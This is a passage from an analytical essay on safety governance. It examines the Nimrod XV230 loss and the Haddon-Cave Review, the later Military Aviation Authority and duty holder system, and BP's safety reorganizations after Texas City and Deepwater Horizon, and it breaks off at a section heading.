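The Chief Engineer's periodic reviews of each aircraft type also ended. He had chaired them personally and cross-examined the officers in charge, who had to justify the aircraft's airworthiness. One former head of engineering policy recalled that "you knew you had to be on top of your airworthiness game" for these reviews.

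The older checks were not fully independent. The audit team worked for the two-star officer who commanded the groups it audited, so it was independent of the groups but not of their commander. But the people in charge had to defend their decisions to expert superiors, as at Naval Reactors.

Baber's superiors were less well placed to question him. Between 2002 and 2005 his immediate managers were a navigator, a supply officer and a pilot, and he did not report to an engineer until 2005. The two-star officer who delegated airworthiness to him supervised about 25 teams and had many other duties. One senior official told Haddon-Cave that "Project Engineers were lonely". The light supervision was partly deliberate, because the reformers had removed layers of management to give team leaders more freedom.

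### The 20 percent goal

While these checks were weakening, the logistics organization's first chief, General Sir Sam Cowan, set a "Strategic Goal" of cutting its output costs, roughly what it spent on supporting the forces, by 20 percent by 2005–06. He told the inquiry that the figure was his own and could have been 15 or 25 percent. The 1998 defence review had already imposed a 3 percent budget cut over three years and assumed further efficiency savings of 3 percent a year. The organization took the expected savings out of budgets at the start of each year, so anyone who failed to make them ran short of money.

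Cowan described the goal as aspirational, denied that it had led directly to any cuts, and said that managers would assess the risks of each measure as it came up. Haddon-Cave rejected this account of the goal and found the plan for assessing risks inadequate, because nobody had considered how 20 percent savings and continual reorganization might together affect safety. From April 2000, a licence condition on organizational change required civil nuclear operators to assess how such changes might affect safety. The ministry did not adopt a similar rule until 2006.

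Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger took over in September 2002, when the organization had achieved only 5.6 of the 20 percentage points. He admitted to the inquiry that he'd had "no idea" whether the target was achievable, but he sped up the program. His plan required every team to cut the total cost of owning its equipment by 10 percent by March 2004 and by another 10 percent a year later. The organization's 2003 business plan listed 12 top-level risks, none of which concerned safety or airworthiness.

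There is some direct evidence that the shortage of money affected the aircraft. An official safety report for 2003 maintained that airworthiness had not suffered, but it also recorded that lack of funding had prevented some modifications that would have improved it. Team leaders had to meet savings targets with set dates and percentages while also keeping aircraft airworthy, which was much harder for their superiors to measure.

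### The warning in 1998

The RAF already had reason to think that the Nimrod fleet could not safely take much more pressure. In 1997 two senior RAF officers asked the Inspectorate of Flight Safety to review the fleet's airworthiness. The review team reported on 24 July 1998 that the Nimrod force had too few people, declining experience and poor morale, and was trying to keep up its old level of activity with fewer serviceable aircraft. The team described a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands, and called for managers who were "closely attuned to the incipient threat to safe standards".

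Notes of a meeting that September dismissed these concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". Another official document expressed regret that the report contained gossip. Haddon-Cave called the warnings prescient and said he had heard many of the same complaints when he visited the Nimrod base ten years later.

The dismissal counts against explaining the accident mainly by the loss of independent checks. In September 1998 the RAF still had its Chief Engineer and its Inspectorate, and the project teams and the 20 percent goal did not yet exist. The inspectors were independent enough to write an unwelcome report, but its recipients could dismiss it. Unlike a British nuclear safety committee, the inspectors had no outside regulator to make anyone reply.

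### The Nimrod safety case

The team had another chance to find the danger when it commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod in 2001. New regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. According to the Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems, whose predecessor companies had built and modified the aircraft, identified and assessed the hazards in the first two phases. The project team completed the third phase by deciding what to do about the remaining risks. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The safety case cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, a summary by an aviation safety consultancy.

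One entry, hazard H73, concerned a duct that carried very hot air through a compartment where leaking fuel could collect. BAE Systems did not assess this hazard properly. The company left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", and H73 was in both groups. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company deliberately did not tell its customer how much remained unfinished, and gave the impression that the work was ready for signature.

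Baber's project team could have discovered this by reading BAE Systems' reports carefully, but it did not. It had given the task to its safety manager, who was relatively junior and got too little supervision. The team accepted the work and then classed H73 as "tolerable". The team had embedded safety staff, but its safety manager lacked the seniority or support to challenge a large contractor, so being close to the work helped little.

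QinetiQ was outside both the project team and BAE Systems, but it signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports and sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting. QinetiQ was also less independent than its title implied, because the project team was its customer. A company that hopes for more work from a client has some reason not to delay the client's project, though Haddon-Cave's summary attributes the failure to a lax and compliant approach and does not mention a fear of losing business.

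QinetiQ's role was also unclear. In June 2003 Baber signed a report naming QinetiQ as the "Independent Safety Assessor". Haddon-Cave later found that the team had never properly appointed anyone to audit the safety case, and that QinetiQ had never clarified its role. The confusion was common across the ministry. In December 2002 the consultants Advantage had reported that different teams took the "A" in "ISA" to mean adviser, assessor, assurer or auditor. Unlike an adviser, who can comment on whatever the client shows her, an auditor has to look for evidence herself. BAE Systems and the project team could both feel reassured by QinetiQ's signature without agreeing on what QinetiQ had checked.

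### Why nobody else caught the errors

The ministry examined the Nimrod team while the safety case was under way. In February 2004, a preliminary audit report called the team's safety management system "comprehensive and robust (albeit probably expensive)". Another audit, in September 2005, found that most of the team's activities dealt adequately with safety and airworthiness, and that it was managing the data in its electronic hazard log well. BAE Systems had filled that log during the first phase, and someone still needed to check whether its entry for the hot-air duct was correct.

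A committee of specialists also followed the airworthiness of the RAF's fixed-wing aircraft. Project teams regularly reported to it, and it heard that the Nimrod safety case was making progress, but the Nimrod team wrote those reports itself. The committee had also lost standing. The Chief Engineer had once chaired it, but a group captain, the same rank as Baber, chaired one meeting in 2004. That year, members discussed whether to abolish it.

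The three organizations that worked on the safety case all assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, according to the Review, as quoted by Parallel Project Training. They treated the safety case as paperwork that would confirm this. It was a shared failure, much like the one at Davis-Besse. A hot-air duct ruptured on a different Nimrod in November 2004, which was another warning, but no one corrected the assessment in response.

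On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230 caught fire shortly after refueling in the air and exploded before reaching Kandahar airfield. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refueling and that the hot-air duct had ignited it. BAE Systems responded that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage had disappeared, but accident investigators in Britain and the US Air Force supported the main findings of the RAF's board of inquiry, including the duct as the source of ignition. According to Army Technology, Baber told the inquest that mistakes had been made in a hazard assessment that could have identified the fault.

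### How much the merged roles explain

Haddon-Cave blamed ten people: three at BAE Systems, three in the project team, two at QinetiQ and the two logistics chiefs. He also blamed budget cuts, constant reorganization and the weaker checks. He acknowledged that the effects of the ten changes to the airworthiness system were hard to separate, but had no doubt that together they did serious damage.

The dates help a little in explaining the mistakes in the safety case. The ministry removed the two-star level in April 2005, but by Haddon-Cave's account the safety case was already finished by the beginning of that year, so losing that level can't explain the mistakes. It might have reduced the chance of someone correcting them in the 17 months before the crash, and Baber said he felt "abandoned" after the level was removed. The Chief Engineer and the Inspectorate had gone before or during the work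 on the safety case, so their absence is a more plausible explanation.

Manufacturers had introduced the relevant design flaws in about 1969, 1979 and 1989, well before the project teams existed. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the offshore industry, Haddon-Cave (2013) traced seven steps to the accident over more than 30 years. The reorganization and the cuts were the fifth, after poor design, a history of fuel leaks, heavier use and the aircraft's age. The airworthiness system of the 1990s, which he considered a high point, had not removed the danger. But the project team failed at a more specific task, because the safety case required it to look for exactly this kind of hazard.

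Delays to the Nimrod's replacement also mattered, because XV230 would probably have left service before September 2006 if the new aircraft had arrived on time. Bernard Gray's *Review of Acquisition* found that late programs across the ministry left it paying to keep old equipment running. The project teams were supposed to shorten such delays, but separating Baber's two jobs would not have brought the new aircraft into service sooner.

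QinetiQ's conduct is the strongest reason to doubt that merged roles were decisive. The company had no responsibility for the Nimrod's budget or availability, yet it approved reports it had not read. A separate project engineer who also believed the aircraft was safe anyway might have done the same.

The best evidence on the other side is Haddon-Cave's finding that Baber was so preoccupied with other duties that he gave the safety case too little priority, and that the team's head of air vehicle was similarly absorbed in negotiating support contracts. Baber told the inquiry that reorganization had shifted the balance from safety toward business. He had an obvious interest in that explanation, but it is easier to believe because in December 2004 he had successfully argued for keeping the airworthiness committee, writing that airworthiness should come first in everything the organization did.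 He seems unlikely to have written that letter if he cared so little about safety that he would have neglected it in any job.

A better test would compare the Nimrod team with teams that faced the same cuts but had a separate project engineer. By 2009 the leaders of some large projects had chosen not to hold both posts themselves. If those projects' safety cases had fewer unassessed hazards, it would be reasonable to blame the merger of the posts. Haddon-Cave's chapter on the reorganization reports no such comparison, and one aircraft from one of about 130 teams can't show how the teams generally performed.

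The ministry merged safety with delivery and lost outside checks in the same reform. Naval Reactors had also merged safety and delivery, but it kept strong checks around its director. Haddon-Cave did not object to organizing by project, but he argued that the change called for stronger checks and that the ministry had weakened them instead.

### Had airworthiness already declined?

Some critics think Haddon-Cave's account starts too late. An unsigned web page, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, traces the failures to a 1987 RAF supply policy. It alleges that the organizations under the Chief Engineer continued the policy through the 1990s despite receiving regular internal audit reports of the harm. It also alleges that Haddon-Cave received this evidence and disregarded it. The page partly defends Baber, arguing that he should have inherited a continuously maintained safety case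 and that he did more than his predecessors by commissioning one.

The page's claim that its evidence is "irrefutable" is too strong. Its defence of Baber, for instance, assumes that earlier teams already had to keep a safety case, whereas the Review dates the requirement for military aircraft to September 2002. But Haddon-Cave's own chapter supports the broader point that the decline began before 1998. The inspectors' warning described a fleet that was already short of people and experience. The chapter also records repeated defence cuts after the Cold War and the loss of more than half of the RAF's flight safety staff after a reorganization in 1996.

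The date when the decline began affects the case for each remedy. Haddon-Cave wanted the RAF to have a Chief Engineer again, which makes most sense if airworthiness was well managed until the ministry abolished the post. If the critics are right, earlier Chief Engineers presided over part of the decline, and a powerful engineer inside the service was not enough to stop it. Haddon-Cave also recommended an independent airworthiness authority, and in December 2009 the government told Parliament that it would create one (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009).

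## The Military Aviation Authority and duty holders after the Nimrod review

The Ministry of Defence accepted Haddon-Cave's main remedy, which had two parts. On 1 April 2010 it formed the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) to write the safety rules for military flying and audit those who must follow them. The MAA is outside both the commands that fly the aircraft and the delivery teams that buy and support them. Inside the commands, the ministry appointed duty holders, named commanders who are personally answerable for risk to life in the flying under their command.

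Safety depends more on the duty holders than on the regulator. In a presentation, the Military Aviation Authority (2014) reported that it had 250 staff, about 60 percent of them military, and regulated about 104,000 people. With one member of staff for roughly 400 people, it can check only a sample of their work.

### The government's response to the Review

In December 2009 the government accepted 80 of the Review's 84 recommendations. Three of the four it rejected were minor. The government thought that renaming safety cases "risk cases" would confuse people, and it preferred working with existing professional bodies to creating a single one for safety experts. It also kept the title of the procurement organization's Director General Change, which Haddon-Cave wanted to change to Director General Stability.

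The fourth concerned release to service, the authorization an aircraft type needs before a service can fly it. Haddon-Cave wanted the MAA to take it over. The government left it with senior officers in each service who were separate from daily flying operations, arguing that his proposal offered too little agility and control over emergency clearances. The MAA examines the evidence before the first release, but each service still authorizes its own aircraft. Blackburn complained in *Ministers should always be ultimately accountable*, published in the Spectator, that responsibility seemed to stop with those officers and never reach a minister.

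The count of 80 also makes the response look more complete than it was, because the government accepted some recommendations only "in principle". Haddon-Cave wanted ring-fenced money and staff for the MAA, but the government gave it an ordinary budget within the ministry. In 2012 the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* noted that the MAA had never reached full strength. Haddon-Cave also wanted the MAA to own each aircraft's safety case, but the government gave that job to the duty holders.

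### Three levels of duty holder

| Level | Who holds the post | Main responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Senior | The head of the Royal Navy, Army or RAF | Resourcing the safety system and appointing the other two levels by name |
| Operating | A two-star officer | Owning the safety case for each aircraft type |
| Delivery | Usually the commander of an air station | The safety of flying and maintenance in that command |

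Despite the name, a delivery duty holder commands flying and does not belong to a delivery team.

The MAA treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for people involved in the flying, and a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, a duty holder may accept a risk only if it is as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that reducing it further would take effort out of all proportion to the benefit. A shared matrix grades each hazard by severity and likelihood. A station commander can keep the lesser risks but must pass up the most serious ones, along with any that the station can't reduce enough with its own people and money.

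Like an airline's accountable executive, a duty holder both runs the operation and answers for its safety. *RA 1020*, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) regulation on duty holders, bars the ordinary chain of command from directing or trying to influence duty holders' safety decisions. It also requires the MAA to endorse each operating and delivery duty holder, who must have experience of supervising flying. But it sets no separate rules for their appraisal or promotion, so a station commander may still worry that cancelling too many flights will harm their career.

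### The engineer inside the delivery team

The engineer responsible for an aircraft type's airworthiness still works inside the delivery team. Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), the ministry's procurement and support organization, appoints a senior project engineer in each aircraft team as the "type airworthiness authority". Under the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1015*, this engineer controls the aircraft's design and must tell the duty holder when the airworthiness risk changes.

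The engineer receives authority through the DE&S management line, as Baber did on the Nimrod, but with more protection. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1003* requires the MAA to endorse the engineer before DE&S issues the letter granting authority. The engineer should accept the letter only after judging that the available resources are enough, and the letter expires if nobody reviews it within a year.

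Baber had been both team leader and project engineer, and the government also agreed in principle that team leaders should avoid holding both posts. The 2012 auditors found that team leaders no longer normally held both, although at least one still did.

The engineer must ensure that someone independent evaluates and audits the team's safety assessment. This check is still weak if the team chooses and pays the evaluator, who then has the same reason to be agreeable that QinetiQ had on the Nimrod.

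The division of work also leaves duty holders answering for things they don't fully control. In June 2015 the MAA rewrote its rule to make them more accountable for safe operation than for airworthiness or maintenance. It argued in *NAA 15/26* (2015) that duty holders had no authority over the standards of airworthiness and maintenance work. Within weeks it restored the old text in *NAA 15/31* (2015) because it had not consulted properly. This procedural reason did not address the argument for the change.

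### How a newly found defect moves through the chain

Suppose mechanics at an RAF station find that a bundle of wires has been rubbing against a fuel pipe. They ground the aircraft and file a report. The station commander, as delivery duty holder, can immediately ground the station's other aircraft of the same type.

The report also goes to the type airworthiness authority, an engineer who asks the manufacturer whether the wires follow the same route on every aircraft. If they do, the engineer tells the duty holders that the risk has changed and can issue an instruction to inspect the whole fleet. Only someone with a letter of airworthiness authority may approve an instruction that directs work on the aircraft.

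The operating duty holder then decides whether the type can keep flying. If the evidence doesn't show that the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, routine flying must stop. Withdrawing the safety statement, the duty holder's formal declaration that the risks are acceptable, also grounds the type. The MAA can intervene from outside, and in 2025–26 it issued a notice that halted all crewed flying at one unit, according to the Defence Safety Authority's *DSA Annual Assurance Report* (2026).

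The permanent repair may be expensive, and if budget planners refuse to pay for it, the duty holder can record a formal objection, which the MAA can see for as long as it stands. A named officer or official of at least two-star rank must take responsibility for any decision to overrule it. Even if the objection is overruled, nobody can force the duty holder to accept the risk, so the aircraft can stay on the ground. Before the Nimrod loss, no one had to take personal responsibility for how budget savings affected a particular aircraft.

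Military operations are the main exception. An operational commander can order a flight outside the limits the duty holder has set, but must accept the risk and justify the decision. Operating outside the limits should normally last no more than 72 hours. If the commander and the duty holder seriously disagree, the dispute can go up to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces.

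The new system depends on someone reporting the defect. In November 2011, 19 months after the system began, Flight Lieutenant Sean Cunningham, a pilot in the RAF's Red Arrows display team, died when his ejection seat fired on the ground and the parachute did not open. An overtightened bolt had jammed the mechanism. The manufacturer, Martin-Baker, had known for years that this could happen and had warned some other users but not the ministry, so the duty holders could not take the warning into account. A court fined the company £1.1 million in 2018.

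### The move into the Defence Safety Authority

In April 2015 the MAA became part of the new Defence Safety Authority (DSA), which also regulates fields such as shipping, land systems and nuclear safety and includes the ministry's accident investigators. Haddon-Cave had wanted a full-time three-star officer to head the aviation regulator. The DSA has a three-star director general, but the MAA's director is now a two-star officer.

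The Defence Safety Authority (DSA) is well separated from the service chiefs, although its military staff can return to a service they have audited. It works under a charter from the Secretary of State for Defence, to whom it gives its own assessment of how safely the services operate. It is much less independent of ministers. A Secretary of State issued the charter and could change it, whereas Parliament sets the powers of the civil nuclear regulator. The ministry also provides the DSA's budget, and the DSA claims only "operational independence".

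Combining the regulator with the accident investigators creates another difficulty because an investigation may find fault with the MAA's own rules. Under the 2014 arrangements, the head of each inquiry was appointed from outside the MAA and reported to the ministry's top civil servant if the rules might have contributed to the accident. The 2012 auditors had noted that the MAA's charter did not include this safeguard.

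Outsiders have sometimes examined the MAA. The MAA External Audit Panel (2017) included people from the civil aviation and workplace safety regulators. It reported that a 2014 panel had judged the MAA effective and the Review's recommendations implemented as intended. But the MAA's director had requested the 2017 audit, which made it a weaker check than one imposed from outside.

### Paperwork, caution and personal liability

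An RAF engineer working with Loughborough University studied how the reforms affected people at RAF Waddington, a frontline base in Lincolnshire. The engineer interviewed 30 people there by March 2011 and 21 in 2016, including four from the first group. Most thought the organization was safer after the Review, though few thought it was as safe as it should be.

Staff across the RAF filed more than 1,000 error reports in the year after the Review, compared with 10 in 2008 under an older reporting system. Better training and easier reporting probably explain much of the rise. The increase is good evidence that people had become more willing to report mistakes, but not that they made fewer.

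Interviewees complained most often about paperwork. One joked that the base now had "more people assuring than turning spanners", and another worried that form-filling left too little time to find out what could go wrong. Most still considered the new checks necessary. At a conference reported in the Military Aviation Authority's *Strengthening Air Safety* (2019), the MAA's director described a move from audits at fixed intervals to audits based on risk, which he expected to allow a "mentoring and guiding relationship" with the people it regulates. That relationship may make the MAA's advice more useful, but it can also make it harder for the MAA to be strict.

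In the first interviews, some people thought the RAF had become too cautious, partly because it feared legal action. By 2016 many insisted that it was not risk-averse, and some suspected managers of using that phrase to avoid looking closely at safety concerns. Most thought operational needs would always come before safety. If they were right, excessive caution was no longer the main problem.

Fear of personal liability has some basis. The ministry is a Crown body, so the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, cannot prosecute it, but individual officers do not share that immunity. The MAA replies that commanders at every level already have a duty of care under common law and the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. The law requires them to do what is reasonably practicable, which is much less than preventing every accident.

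A stronger objection is that duty holders answer for risks but don't choose the people who help manage them. Waddington's station commander had little control over who filled key safety posts, and some went to people who could not deploy for medical or personal reasons. Under the MAA's own rule, operating duty holders should have "all the levers" they need. Without them, personal accountability mainly gives duty holders a reason to document their objections.

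The interviewees were all volunteers from one base, where the interviewer had worked, so their accounts can't show how common such problems were elsewhere. They do explain how a commander could hold full legal responsibility without having enough practical control.

### Later accidents and recent assessments

The collision of two Tornado jets over the Moray Firth in July 2012, which killed three airmen, illustrates that shortage of control. The service inquiry, the military's formal investigation, listed the lack of a collision warning system among the contributing factors. The ministry had been considering such a system for years, but a duty holder could not simply buy one. They could restrict flying, accept the risk or keep pressing for money.

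The loss of Hawk XX204 on 20 March 2018 tested how the system handled a routine training risk. A Red Arrows pilot took off from RAF Valley in Wales and practised an engine failure by turning back toward the runway at low height with little power. The jet stalled too low to recover. The pilot ejected, but Corporal Jonathan Bayliss, an engineer in the back seat, was killed. The service inquiry found that tiredness and distraction may have affected the pilot, and the Hawk had no stall warning device.

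By then the duty holders and the MAA had been in place for years. The exercise was a standard one, so they needed to ask whether the benefit of practising it in a real aircraft justified the danger, especially with a passenger who had no part in the training, rather than discover an obscure defect. Neither accident can show whether the reforms made flying safer overall. That would require comparing accident rates from before and after 2010, adjusted for the type and amount of flying.

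The regulators' assessments have improved only modestly. In 2015 the Military Aviation Authority's *Defence Air Safety Annual Report* gave only "Limited Assurance" of air safety. In 2026 the DSA rated the RAF's safety "moderate", the second-highest of four grades, and noted strengths in aviation. It rated the Navy, the Army and DE&S "limited". The 2026 grades cover all kinds of safety, so they are not directly comparable with the 2015 one.

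DE&S's grade matters for aviation because the engineers responsible for aircraft types work there. The DSA found that DE&S was short of qualified staff and that its safety checks varied in quality. Mid-air collision, which the MAA had listed among its top risks in 2014, was still among the top five for most duty holders, and small drones had increased the risk.

The DSA also supported part of the complaint about paperwork, observing that people across defence tended to treat committees, internal reports and expressions of confidence as proof that they were controlling risks. At the end of March 2026, 394 recommendations from its investigations were still open, down from 467 a year earlier, while open enforcement actions had risen from 35 to 44.

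The ministry is now changing its duty-holding arrangements as part of a wider reorganization, which took effect on 1 April 2026. It assessed the new structure's effect on safety beforehand, which it had not done in the years before the Nimrod loss, and the DSA welcomed this. But the DSA warned that the processes for escalating risks and funding fixes were still largely untested, and asked for clear evidence before the ministry changes arrangements made in response to earlier accidents.

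## BP: business-unit autonomy, Texas City and the central safety function

In the early 2000s, the manager of a BP refinery was responsible for risk to life, like a duty holder in the British armed forces, but also for profit, and had wide freedom over how to manage both. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people. BP responded by creating a central safety function, which it strengthened after the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010.

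### Autonomy and performance contracts

John Browne, who became chief executive in 1995, had developed BP's way of working while he ran its exploration and production business. The leader of each business unit decided how to run it, with support from the head office and networks of colleagues. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) quoted Browne as wanting managers to be "entrepreneurs, not bureaucrats". BP had set up the panel after the Texas City explosion. James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, led it, and Bowman, a former director of Naval Reactors, was a member.

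Each refinery was a business unit, and its manager signed a yearly performance contract that set targets and helped determine the manager's bonus. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that financial results and cost cutting carried the most weight in these contracts, while health, safety and environment together usually counted for less than 20 percent. Baker's panel put the share at about 30 percent.

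The safety targets were also the wrong ones for preventing an explosion. They covered deaths, injuries, days off work and vehicle accidents, which mostly measure personal safety, the prevention of falls and other accidents that typically hurt one worker at a time. Process safety, the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions that can kill many people at once, depends on things like sound pipes, working alarms and correctly sized relief valves. Injury figures can stay low for years while a refinery's pipes corrode.

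BP's head office kept control of finance, tax and legal work but left most health and safety work to the businesses. Engineers Ireland's *Texas City refinery explosion* quotes Hopkins's advice that anyone who wants to know what matters to an organization should look at what it centralizes.

Head office also set cost targets. In 1999 Browne told business units to cut cash costs by at least 25 percent from 1998 levels by 2001. Like the Ministry of Defence's 20 percent goal, this target was set without regard to the condition of particular equipment. One refinery leader thought the cut was unsafe and refused to make all of it, but Texas City came close to the full 25 percent. Autonomy could therefore protect a refinery if its leader was willing to defy head office.

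### Where the process safety engineers worked

The Texas City refinery had belonged to Amoco, an American oil company that merged with BP at the end of 1998. Amoco had a corporate process safety group that wrote detailed standards and reported to a senior vice president. After the merger, BP dismantled this structure to save money and relied partly on voluntary groups in which refineries shared good practice.

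At Texas City, a manager and four coordinators led the hazard studies and oversaw the safety review of 1,500 to 2,000 changes to the plant each year. If a coordinator wanted to connect an old vent stack to a flare, which burns off escaping vapor safely, she would have to convince her manager, who reported to the refinery's head of health, safety and environment. That person would have to convince the site leader, who would then need the money from BP's refining executives.

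According to Engineers Ireland, the head of health, safety and environment did not understand process safety and had little interest in learning about it. The only safety measure in this person's incentive scheme was personal safety. From 2001 to 2004, the process safety group was even further removed from the refinery's leader in the organization because it belonged to a department that served several BP sites.

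The engineers could still warn senior managers despite the reporting line, but they had no money or authority to fix the problems they reported. In September 2004 the process safety manager told the site leader that the refinery was not completing many of its process safety actions. A presentation to BP's refining leaders that month classed Texas City as high risk.

### The explosion

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit after maintenance pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The gauge showed the level falling when it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm failed. Liquid overflowed into a pipe, forced open the relief valves and filled an old drum. It then shot out of the drum's stack, which was open to the air, and formed a vapor cloud that an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 contractors working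 in and around temporary trailers, some of which were as close as 121 feet to the drum, and injured another 180 people.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board traced many of these failures to earlier management decisions. The operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row, and BP had cut the central training staff from 28 to eight. Managers knew before the restart that the gauge was faulty. In 2002 engineers had proposed connecting the stack to a flare, but BP chose a cheaper option. Nobody carried out the safety review before the restart, which should have cleared nonessential people from the area.

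Some of the failures predated BP's decentralized structure. Amoco's standards called for replacing blowdown stacks during major modifications, yet in 1997 it replaced the refinery's blowdown drum and stack with similar equipment and did not connect them to a flare. Capital spending at the refinery fell by 84 percent between 1992 and 2000, when Amoco owned the site for most of the period. Amoco's central process safety group had written good standards but had not ensured that the refinery followed them or had enough money to do so, so restoring the group would not have been enough to make Texas City safe.

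### Who heard the warnings

In 2002 a study ordered by the site's new director warned of a possible major accident, citing more than 80 releases of oil or gas in two years. A follow-up study attributed the problems to a decade of reduced maintenance spending. In January 2005 consultants who had surveyed 1,080 employees reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Eight days before the explosion, the refinery's own safety plan warned that the site would likely "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

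Not all of this reached Browne. BP's policy required each business unit leader to send him an annual safety report, but these reports went to the refining vice president's staff, who combined them. The combined report Browne received for 2004 described "real advancements" and left out three major accidents at Texas City that year, which had killed three people.

Executives just below Browne knew much more. In February 2005, Texas City managers told two refining vice presidents about the survey, the deaths and the budget cuts. According to the refining business's safety vice president, senior executives considered stepping in further but decided against it because injury rates had improved. The site leader had also argued against a proposed 25 percent cut in capital spending for 2005, and got less than half of it restored. The process safety engineers therefore needed to reach someone who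 could provide more money. Better access to the site leader would have helped them only a little, since he already agreed that the refinery needed it.

The injury figures were misleading. While the refinery reported its "best ever" injury rate, leaks and spills rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Over the same period, the share of process safety actions completed fell from 95 to 79 percent. The process safety manager noted that the decline followed BP's 2003 decision to stop counting these actions toward bonuses. Other things were changing at Texas City too, but the timing suggests that managers responded to the change in bonuses.

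The federal workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), had concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates. Because Texas City's injury rate was low, OSHA and BP both overlooked the danger. After the explosion, OSHA found 301 violations committed deliberately or with plain indifference, and BP paid a $21 million fine.

The Baker panel found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five of BP's US refineries. But Cherry Point, in Washington State, had a very open and trusting culture under the same corporate structure, while Texas City did not. Texas City had had nine managers since 1997, compared with two at Cherry Point. Corporate structure alone can't easily explain such differences, although a decentralized company does depend more on good local managers. The panel could not determine whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money for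 safety. The Chemical Safety Board, whose job was to find the causes of the Texas City accident, blamed cost cutting and pressure to produce.

### Central changes before Deepwater Horizon

BP created a Safety and Operations function under John Mogford, who had led the company's own investigation of Texas City and now reported directly to Browne. The function wrote standards, developed training and audited the businesses. Mogford had a five-year budget, but line managers remained entirely responsible for safe operation.

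In 2006 BP also required every refinery to appoint an engineering authority, an engineer who advised on technical standards. The engineering authority could take a disagreement with the plant manager up what BP called a "strong dotted line" that ended with the group engineering director, who could overrule the manager. This gave the engineers an independent route for appeals, although they still reported to the plant manager.

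These changes took time even in the refineries. BP gave refineries until 2008 to meet its most critical engineering practices and until 2011 to meet the rest. In 2009 OSHA fined BP $87 million for failing to fix problems identified after the Texas City explosion, according to Offshore Engineer's *Macondo mess triggers BP shakeup*.

On April 20, 2010, a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and the Deepwater Horizon rig caught fire, killing 11 people and injuring 17. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) listed organizational learning, safety indicators and corporate governance among its key issues. All three had been central to the Texas City investigation.

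BP had concentrated many of its reforms on refining, but the well belonged to the exploration and production business. Mogford's function covered the whole company, but mostly through standards and audits. According to Understanding Society's *Safety culture or safety behavior?* (2018), a discussion of Hopkins's work, BP's safety experts had very little power before the blowout and lacked strong reporting lines to the center. Engineers answered to managers who could immediately weigh good practice against cost and production. Audits every few years would be too infrequent to help an engineer who disagreed with an immediate decision about the well.

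### Specialists who could intervene

In September 2010 Bob Dudley, the incoming chief executive, announced a new function called Safety and Operational Risk. Dittrick, in *BP sets up safety division, restructures upstream*, reported that it would place its own experts in the operating businesses, including refineries and exploration projects, and could intervene in any of BP's technical activities. It would also set common standards and audit the businesses against them. Its head, Mark Bly, reported directly to Dudley, according to EHS Today's *BP Creates New Safety and Risk Division* (2010). The arrangement was a hybrid, since the experts worked in the businesses but belonged to the central function.

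| Period | Specialists' route to the top | Power over site managers |
|---|---|---|
| Texas City, 2004–05 | Through the head of health, safety and environment to the site leader | Mainly reviews and advice |
| Refineries from 2006 | Through the plant manager, with a dotted line to the group engineering director | The group engineering director could overrule a plant manager |
| All operating businesses from late 2010 | Through the central function to the chief executive | Embedded specialists could intervene, and the head of the function could stop work |

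Early accounts of BP's new safety unit differed on who could stop a job. Claims Journal's *BP to Restructure, Create New Safety Unit* (2010) reported that representatives in each business unit would have authority to intervene. A BP spokesman told The Wall Street Journal (2010) that specialists who found a breach of standards could go straight to Bly, who had authority to stop the work. The difference matters on an oil rig because an expert who has to phone London may lose the time needed to prevent an accident.

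BP also claimed that the new powers would have prevented the Deepwater Horizon accident, because safety specialists could have vetoed the decisions that led to it. That is possible but far from certain. On the day of the blowout, people on the rig judged a pressure test successful when its results should have led them to conclude that the well was not sealed. A specialist who misread the test in the same way would have had no reason to veto anything.

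The function was fully operational by June 2011, according to PropertyCasualty360's *BP's Massive New Safety Program Now Operational* (2011). The announcements described its powers but gave no evidence of how specialists used them. Even a count of stopped jobs would be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean that managers were fixing problems before anyone had to step in, or that specialists were reluctant to confront managers. Nigel Bowker, a former BP safety manager, welcomed the change in The Wall Street Journal but warned that it needed enough management attention, staff and money.

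Bob Fryar succeeded Bly in 2013. In 2020 a new chief executive, Bernard Looney, broke up BP's exploration and refining divisions and named a leadership team with no separate safety executive. Embedded specialists can keep a separate reporting line after such a change, but that line is weaker if it leads to an executive who also has production targets.

### Hopkins's case and the case for line ownership

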